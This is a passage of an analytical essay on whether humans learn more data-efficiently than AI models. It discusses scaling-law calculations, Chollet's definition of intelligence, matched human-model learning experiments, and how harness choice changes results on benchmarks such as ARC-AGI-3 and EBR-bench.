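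The essay's author replies that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm, given about two years of varied driving, would have perhaps a 60% chance of matching a human driver. If it drove around the clock, that would be about 17,500 hours, almost 600 times as much driving as Byrnes's learner gets but less than a fifth of the teenager's total experience. Nobody has run either experiment, and the author accepts that some algorithmic ideas are still missing.

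### The data needed for each further skill

Earlier experience can't fully explain the gap between people and models if models also learn slowly after pretraining, which Patel considers a separate problem. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill. The companies that supply this data advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files.

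This comparison has a better starting point because it sets an educated adult against a pretrained model, but the result still depends on the unit of data. Patel notes that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while reinforcement learning with GRPO makes a model attempt each one hundreds or thousands of times. If both practise on 100 problems, the student twice each and the model 1,000 times each, the model uses the same number of problems as the student but 500 times as many attempts.

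Counting information gives another answer. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much a model can learn from each token in the two kinds of training. In pretraining, the correct next token provides at most about 16 bits at first, and about 3 bits once the model can predict most text well. In reinforcement learning, the model may generate 10,000 tokens or more before a checker marks its answer right or wrong. If it succeeds with probability p, the mark provides on average

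−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A right-or-wrong mark provides at most 1 bit of information when the chance of success is 0.5, but only 0.47 bits when it is 0.9 and 0.08 when it is 0.99. In the example with 100 problems, if each attempt took 10,000 tokens, the model would generate a billion tokens and receive at most 100,000 bits from the marks. The student may get far more from each attempt by reading a worked solution or asking a teacher, so part of the difference could come from the feedback rather than the learner. These figures are upper limits, however, and a bit about whether a solution works may be more useful than several bits about the wording of a web comment.

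Companies may also buy more expert data than their models need. Patel himself points out that a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions, so even very inefficient training can be profitable. Such a company has little reason to find the smallest sufficient dataset, and it may also want a higher success rate than one student would achieve.

A direct test would use a skill that is new to both people and models, such as an unpublished programming language, and record performance after each additional example. The in-context examples in the LessWrong essay suggest that models might do well on simple versions of this test. Patel's examples concern skills that need practice and judgement, where reading a manual is not enough. Both claims could be right for the kinds of task they cover.

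### Could a larger model make up the difference?

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain is larger than any current model by most estimates. Patel argues that size still can't explain the gap, using a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to the results of over 400 language models. Its name, the Chinchilla scaling law, comes from a model they trained according to their findings:

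L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the results.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so with a fixed budget, 1% more weights means about 1% fewer tokens. The extra weights reduce A/N^α by about α% of its value, and the missing tokens increase B/D^β by about β% of its value. At the best division of the budget, called the compute-optimal point, these changes cancel out:

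α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The loss above E is then (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With unlimited weights, A/N^α disappears, and a smaller number of tokens D′ gives the same loss if B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Solving for the saving in data gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published graph and estimated the constants again. They found that the original software had stopped before reaching the best values. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on balancing model size and data.

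The formula may still be inaccurate for extremely large models with little data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula's errors are largest when model size and data are far out of balance. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power, k, before adding E. The formula for the saving stays the same, because two losses are still equal only if the sums are equal.

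| Fit | α | β | Saving in data with unlimited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Correction by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, existing set of runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Patel's figure of about 10 is therefore roughly right, and if anything too high. If the brain's 100 trillion synapses correspond to 100 trillion weights, it has 20 times as many weights as the 5 trillion Patel assumes for a leading model. By the corrected fit, the brain's actual size would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 4.

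The saving is much larger for a model that starts away from the compute-optimal point. Developers often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models cost less to run. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the corrected fit puts the saving at a factor of about 170. Size may therefore explain a good deal of the gap for small models, such as those in cars, but 170 is still far below 50,000.

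Applying the formula to people requires more assumptions than applying it to models. With unlimited weights, it doesn't matter how many weights correspond to a synapse, but B, β and E would need to have the same values for a brain. That would require the same learning method, the same kind of data and the same goal of predicting text. People don't share this goal, and according to the LessWrong essay, even models from 2022 predict the next token better than people do. Nobody reaches a leading model's loss after 200 million words, so the human figure isn't a point on this curve.

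Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The calculation supports this claim if the claim means that adding weights to current models won't make them learn from as little data as people do. The calculation doesn't show whether the difference comes from a better learning method, evolved priors, richer experience or a different goal.

### Spending more compute on the same data

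Adding weights is only one way to use more compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) looked for the best way to train on fixed data with unlimited compute. Its best recipe repeated the data, limited overfitting (fitting accidental details of the data), used larger models and combined several independently trained ones. With 200 million tokens, close to Patel's figure for a human childhood, this recipe did as well as the baseline would with 5.17 times as much data. Developers have had little reason to use such methods while new text was cheaper than extra computation.

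Gains in sample efficiency are larger in games. The LessWrong essay describes EfficientZero V2, an algorithm that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan and to learn more from past play. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was higher than the human comparison group's. But on 9 of the games, mostly those that require long exploration or have few rewards, people still did better than every algorithm of this type in the comparison.

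Byrnes questions whether such results make algorithms more like people. He considers AlphaZero, a board-game program that trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had learned the rules from only 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still regard the 40 million as important. A person who replays a game in their head could have used that time to observe something new. For an engineer with little data and plenty of computers, imagined games don't use up any of the scarce data. In a comparison of how people and models learn, it is reasonable to count them, which makes the ratio of the model's experience to a person's much higher.

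### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Some researchers use sample efficiency to define intelligence. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and how difficult the tasks are to generalise to. He argues that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can increase it with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge.

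| Term | Meaning | Example: learning to add |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The tasks that count, weighted by their value | Addition, among other school arithmetic |
| Skill | The average score on new cases after training | Accuracy on sums not used for practice |
| Threshold | The skill level that counts as solving the task | 95% correct |
| Priors | What the system has before training | Recognising digits, or a built-in adding circuit |
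| Experience | What it learns from in training | Practice sums, its answers and the corrections |
| Generalisation difficulty | How far the solution has to go beyond what the training cases require | Carrying, if no practice sum involved it |

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) summarises a definition of intelligence based on sample efficiency as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and structural priors needed to acquire them. Of two systems that acquire the same skills equally fast, the one that needs less experience, knowledge and built-in structure therefore scores higher.

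Chollet measures generalisation difficulty with algorithmic complexity. The complexity H(s) of a string of text or code is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and H(s|t) is the length when the program can use t as its input. If S is the shortest program that solves the task, and T is the shortest that does as well as possible on the training cases, then

generalisation difficulty = H(S|T) / H(S).

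Suppose the shortest program for adding any two numbers takes 500 bits. If no practice sum involves a carry, a simpler program that adds each column separately gets every practice sum right. If the instructions for turning the simpler program into the full one take 100 bits, the difficulty is 100/500 = 0.2. If the simpler program were good enough for the test, the difficulty would be 0.

Priors and experience are harder to calculate. Both depend on how much information a system already has about a solution, which Chollet also expresses through algorithmic complexity. But no method can find the shortest program for every string. A researcher can find a short program, which gives an upper limit on the complexity, but usually can't prove that no shorter one exists. For a person, the calculation would also require a complete description of the brain at the start of training.

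Even with perfect calculations, someone would have to decide what counts as a prior. Chollet wants to correct for knowledge about the world, such as the fact that objects persist, but not for innate learning strategies, because he regards these as part of intelligence. He admits that the boundary is partly subjective. For example, the brain's ability to navigate in two dimensions could go on either side. Under his approach, people would rate as more intelligent if evolution mainly gave them a good way of learning than if it mainly gave them knowledge.

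Language models raise a similar problem. If the learner is the whole training procedure, pretraining counts as experience, and the model has used an enormous amount of it. If the learner is the pretrained model, pretraining counts as a prior, and only the examples in the prompt are experience. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a model learns a task with a prior of 0.8 and experience of 0.1, and that a person reaches the same skill with 0.3 of each. The model is three times as efficient if only experience counts, but the person is 1.5 times as efficient if priors are added to experience.

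*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) approves of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to this. It also asks what kind of efficiency Chollet means. Chollet offers the definition as a basis for designing tests and does not claim that it is the only valid one.

For such tests, Chollet proposes keeping priors as equal as possible instead of calculating them. The tasks should require only what people are probably born with, including basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and space, and should avoid language and other acquired knowledge. His ARC puzzles follow this plan. But he says such a test is unsuitable for systems with more priors than it assumes, which would exclude any language model whose pretraining counts as a prior.

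## Experiments in which people and models learn the same material

Estimates of how much data people and models receive over a lifetime compare learners that received different material and ended up with different skills. An experiment can instead teach people and models the same new facts and give both the same test. The experimenter still has to decide whether to measure the model's learning through fine-tuning or in context, because this choice can reverse whether people or models appear to learn faster.

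### A ranking taught through neighbouring pairs

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, taught people and models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by their skill at chess. Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy took the first, third and fifth places in varying order, and Einstein and Elvis Presley took the second and fourth. The people and models already knew the five names, but they could not have worked out the ranking from what they knew.

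The training sentences compared only neighbours in the ranking, for example "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein", and the learner answered true or false. Each of the four neighbouring pairs appeared in one fixed order, once with "better" and once with "worse", which makes eight sentences. The 40 test sentences covered all ten pairs in both orders. Eight were the training sentences, eight reversed the order of a training pair, and 24 compared people who were not neighbours. A learner who remembered the eight training sentences and guessed the rest would score 60% on average.

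Han and McClelland recruited 72 people online. The participants went through the eight sentences 20 times and were told after each answer whether it was right. Short arithmetic exercises interrupted the training. The researchers then fine-tuned three open models with about 70 billion weights each on the same sentences, for 75 repetitions. In a separate in-context condition, they put up to five repetitions, with the answers, in the prompt.

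| Learner | Repetitions to pass 90% on learned sentences | Test score, Einstein above Presley | Test score, Presley above Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (the 54 who learned the sentences) | 10 | 90% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 79% | 73% |
| Models learning in context | 2 or fewer | Between the two | Between the two |

People learned the sentences 3.5 times as fast as the fine-tuned models, but models learning in context were at least five times as fast as people. On the full test, people did best. Whether people learn faster than models in this experiment therefore depends on how the models learn and on whether the target is the learned sentences or the conclusions that follow from them.

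Every fine-tuned model got all eight learned sentences right, but accuracy on the reversed sentences was at chance. If the models scored 100% on the learned sentences and 50% on the reversed ones, their overall results imply about 81% accuracy on indirect comparisons when Einstein ranked above Presley and 71% when he ranked below.

The better results on indirect comparisons are odd, because Han and McClelland had arranged the word order so that each one requires reversing at least one learned sentence. They suspect that the two ends of the ranking are easier to learn. The top player wins every comparison and the bottom player loses every one, so a learner can answer questions about them without chaining facts. This shortcut solves 20 of the 24 indirect sentences, but it would also solve half of the reversed ones, so it can't be the whole explanation.

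Learners probably had expectations about Einstein and Presley, the only indirect pair that involves neither end. Han and McClelland conclude that these expectations influenced people less than they influenced models, because the difference between the two orders was statistically significant only for models. But the differences were similar in size, at 4.6 points for people and 5.8 for fine-tuned models. The experiment included far more model runs than people, which makes a difference of the same size easier to detect for models.

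#### Building a ranking

After the test, 29 of the 54 people reported that they had kept an explicit ranking in mind to a high degree while learning, and 37 reported doing so during the test. These "rankers" scored about 10 points higher than the others and answered indirect questions faster. Han and McClelland attribute people's success mainly to forming a ranking, since participants reorganised separate sentences into one list without being told to. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people who found the task easy may have been more likely to form a ranking and remember doing it.

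The paper also reports that rankers were more common when Presley ranked above Einstein, with a chi-square statistic of 207. In a two-by-two table, that statistic can't exceed the number of people, which was 54. The published counts (15 of 25 people against 14 of 29) give a statistic of about 0.7, which is no evidence of a difference.

When the researchers put the finished ranking in the prompt, Llama 3.1 answered almost every question correctly. When they supplied only the learned sentences relevant to each question, it did less well, though much better than with all the sentences at once. The model could therefore use a compact representation that it had not built itself. But providing the finished ranking removes the hardest part of the task. Having the model first write out the ranking from the sentences would have matched the human rankers more closely.

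#### Exclusions, settings and age

Han and McClelland dropped the 18 people who got less than 80% right in the last four repetitions, and no model run fell below that threshold. The exclusion makes sense for studying what learners infer from facts they know, but it skews a comparison of who learns better, because it removes the weakest quarter of the human group only. If all 18 had guessed on the test, the human averages would have been about 83% and 75%, and the lead over fine-tuned models would have shrunk from 12 and 13 points to 4 and 2. This assumption is pessimistic, since most of the 18 had presumably learned something.

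The figure of 35 repetitions also depends on the training settings, as Han and McClelland acknowledge. They used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, and chose its two main settings from eight combinations. In standard LoRA, the ratio of these settings multiplies the effect of the additional weights, and here that ratio was only 1/128. They put all the sentences into one batch, so the weights changed once per repetition, whereas a person could learn from every answer. Other settings might have required far fewer repetitions, though perhaps with worse test results.

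The models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model. Their failure on reversed sentences is good evidence about fine-tuning models of that generation on a few sentences, but it doesn't show how a system from 2026 would do, especially one that can write and reread notes.

### Models that start from nothing

A pretrained model has already trained on a vast amount of text before it starts such a task. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead used tiny models with random starting weights. They taught 102 adults Brocanto2, a miniature artificial language about a board game, over seven days. The adults judged whether sentences were grammatical and received feedback after each judgement. Their accuracy peaked at 79% on the last day, while a two-layer model trained on the same kind of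 feedback reached 100%.

This study and Han and McClelland's measure different things, although their results look opposite. This one compares the final accuracy of the adults and the models, not how much practice they needed, because its main purpose was to relate the models' internal activity to brain scans. The small models could pass through the material up to 200 times, and the figure of 100% comes from the best version saved during training. The adults also already had a native language, which may have helped with some rules of Brocanto2 and interfered with others.

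The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, applies a similar idea to English. Teams train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track. By Frank's upper estimate, a child hears 100 million words in a little over eight years. A good score after so little text is impressive only if the test requires more than the text contained.

#### Overlap between training and test strings

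In 2025, McCoy and Griffiths trained an LSTM, an older kind of network than the one behind today's language models, on many artificial languages so that it would start from favourable weights when learning a new one. They then gave it 10 or 100 strings from a new language. It seemed to learn very efficiently and to do about as well as a Bayesian learner, a program that weighs possible rules by their prior probability and their fit to the data.

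Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, attribute much of the network's success to test strings that had also appeared in training. In one of the 56 languages, almost 96% of a million test strings were "a" or "aa", and both had appeared in training. In another, only 6 of the 13,717 distinct test strings had appeared in training. Across languages, the network's final error was lower where the overlap was greater, with a correlation of −0.75 after training on 10 strings. Training for longer made the network worse on new strings.

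The language AⁿBⁿ shows how accuracy on randomly drawn test strings can mislead. Each string is n A's followed by n B's, and the probability of each n is (1/3) × (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹, so short strings are much more common. In a training set of 1,000 strings, the longest had n = 16. A program that had stored every string up to n = 16 would recognise 99.8% of randomly drawn test strings without being able to count.

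The original test used the 25 most frequent strings, on which the network got a perfect score after 1,000 examples. When Well and colleagues tested every n up to 1,000, the network predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38. It had generalised to strings more than twice as long as any in its training data, but it had not learned the rule of equal numbers, which the Bayesian learner had. Random sampling satisfies the hold-out principle only if the sampled strings are new, and in a language with a few very common strings, most of them are not.

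### Generalising from one to four numbers

Some tasks need only a few examples and no repetition. In the number game, a player sees one or more numbers from 1 to 100, such as 2 and 8, and judges whether other numbers belong to the same concept. The concept could be a rule, such as powers of two, or a range, such as numbers near 5.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, took answers that earlier researchers had collected from people on 255 sets of one to four numbers, and put the same questions to OpenAI's o1-mini ten times each. They compared both with a Bayesian learner. This learner gives each concept h a prior probability P(h) and, after n examples that all fit, a new probability proportional to

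P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ,

where |h| is how many numbers the concept contains. Smaller concepts gain because the examples would be a greater coincidence under a larger one. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. If the two concepts start out equally likely, the example 8 favours powers of two by 50/6 ≈ 8 to 1, and the examples 2 and 8 favour them by about 69 to 1. To judge a new number, the learner averages over all concepts, weighted by their probabilities.

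People generalised even from one number. Shown only 10, for example, they accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a rule with it, and the Bayesian learner did much the same. Given one number, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number. With four examples, it was about as close to the Bayesian learner as people were. On a scale from 0 (identical patterns of answers) to 1 (completely different), the average distance from the Bayesian learner was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini.

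A simpler rule came closer to o1-mini, at 0.42. It ignores prior probabilities and picks the concept that makes the examples most likely. Given only the example 10, it always picks the concept that contains 10 and nothing else, so it can't generalise from one number. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini's inference strategy makes it less sample-efficient.

The game has no correct answers, though. Someone who says that 20 may not belong with 10 is cautious rather than wrong, and an "efficient" learner is only one that resembles the Bayesian program. Averaging also affects the comparison, because the human figures combine at least nine people per question. If each person has a sharp cutoff in a different place, the average falls off gradually, whereas ten runs of one model are likely to have similar cutoffs. The study is sound evidence that o1-mini, a model from 2024, answered differently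 from people after one example. GPT-4o and two other models generalised even less.

### Practice at a board game

Many jobs require people to improve over days. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures this kind of improvement in models with a little-known card-based board game in which players explore a wilderness. A model plays the opening part ten times. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and the score is the better result from the last two, counted out of 21 objectives that the player has to discover. The model's weights stay fixed, and when the text in its context grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, so the model has to keep specific lessons in a folder of notes.

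Epoch measures how much the practice helps by running the same model separately with only two playthroughs, both scored, and subtracting that result from the practised model's. In July 2026, the gains were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch, had found in July that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategies. Epoch chose not to make the agents reorganise their notes because it considers note-keeping part of the ability being tested.

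Epoch also paid 15 people to play using a similar text interface, and published results for the 13 who did not drop out early. The best of them reached all 21 objectives. When GPT-6 Astra was released, Epoch reported that leading models scored above the human median on average and occasionally matched the best person.

Both Astra and the best human player relied on a card that bypasses much of the game's planning. Epoch banned the card in September and now publishes Astra's score without it, but the people had played in July and August, when it was still allowed. The human record of 21 is therefore harder for models to reach now than it was for the person who set it. Learning gains are not fully comparable either. Epoch measures people's gains from the better of their first two playthroughs, which they knew would not count, so they may have tried less hard. Epoch found no sign of this in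 their game records.

### Unfamiliar video games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests faster learning. Its games take place on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and come without instructions, so the player must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

The score depends on both success and the number of actions taken. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a system that needs no more than this gets full credit. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels carry more weight and the penalty for exceeding the median is quadratic, so a system that takes twice as many actions would get a quarter of the credit. Because actions measure experience, the score tests sample efficiency in Chollet's sense.

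The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. People lose credit for unfinished levels and for using more actions than the median, which by definition about half of those who finish a level do.

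When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with a second one. Models had improved from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, and the further rise to 99.9% came from changing the harness.

#### What the second harness changes

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations instead of cutting off the start. OpenAI had argued for these two settings in July, when they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but the foundation's tests of Astra showed an even larger effect. With reasoning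 effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results the foundation released on 4 December, gives newer scores. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model in the series, came out on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
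|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

A benchmark score is incomplete without the harness, the software used to run the model on the test. Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with one harness and about half that with another. The harness can also change which of two models looks better. Gemini's 97.5% is higher than Claude's 81.2%, but Claude ranks higher on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated error of this kind, which TNW's own coverage also made when it compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. On the standard harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

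The right harness depends on the claim being tested. Comparisons between different companies' models, or between one company's models over time, require the same harness throughout. The second harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember why they made their last move. ARC Prize holds that a truly general system should also manage with the standard harness, where it has to decide for itself what to write down.

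With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This contradicts any general claim that models need more experience than people to learn something new. The foundation had expected models to keep needing more actions than people. But its games are small and follow fixed rules, and it does not present the result as evidence of human-level general intelligence.

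Astra's notes are also relevant to Han and McClelland's finding that models don't form compact representations on their own. In one game, Astra invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a sequence of moves for coloured parts of a mechanism. The harness prompts the model to keep notes, but nobody supplied the notation.

### Designing a fair comparison

In a matched comparison, people and models receive input with the same form as well as the same content. People saw the ARC-AGI-3 games as pictures, while the models received each frame as text. This difference could hurt a model that reads grids poorly, or help one by giving it exact coordinates. Epoch mostly avoided this problem by building the human interface on the same text-based game engine that the models used. However, until 21 August, its instructions were clearer for people than for models about having to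 discover the objectives themselves.

People and models should receive equally informative feedback, equally often. In Han and McClelland's experiment, both received the correct answer to every training sentence, so poorer feedback can't explain why fine-tuning was slower.

Memory aids are harder to match because people and models normally work under different conditions. During the chess test, the models that learned in context had 50 earlier sentences and their answers in the prompt, while people had to rely on memory. An experimenter can measure how much of the result comes from memory and how much from inference by testing people with and without a written record, and models with and without the examples. Tools raise the same issue. In a further test, the ARC Prize Foundation let Astra write and run its own programs, and warned against comparing those results with the results of people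 who had no such tools.

Participants should be paid for whatever the score measures. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, but nothing for using few actions. This gave them a reason to rush through many games, and clicking around is often quicker than thinking. Some participants still restarted levels to improve their efficiency, and a few barely engaged with the games at all. The median number of human actions is therefore probably higher than it would be if people had been paid to use fewer, which makes it easier for a model to beat. Epoch's participants earned $30 an hour and a bonus of up to 50% for high scores, which tied their pay more closely to what was measured.

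A claim about efficiency in general should also account for computing time and money. The Astra run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra needed fewer actions than people but cost far more, so it is the more efficient learner only if actions are the scarce resource.

Exclusions can be less visible than in the chess experiment. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline uses only people who completed a level. If ten people try a level and the four who finish it have a median of 50 actions, the baseline is 50, even though most people failed. This sets a demanding standard for models on hard levels, and readers can't tell from the baseline how many people could meet it. Reporting the completion rate next to the median would give them that information.

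Researchers can't equalise the prior knowledge of an adult and a pretrained model, but they can measure how much of it applies to the task. Testing both before any training shows what they can already do, as Epoch's two-playthrough runs do for models. Using material that is new to everyone also helps. Epoch recruited its players from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and some had played Earthborne Rangers before. Their scores are a useful reference for what people can achieve in the game, but separate results for first-time players would better show how quickly people learn it.
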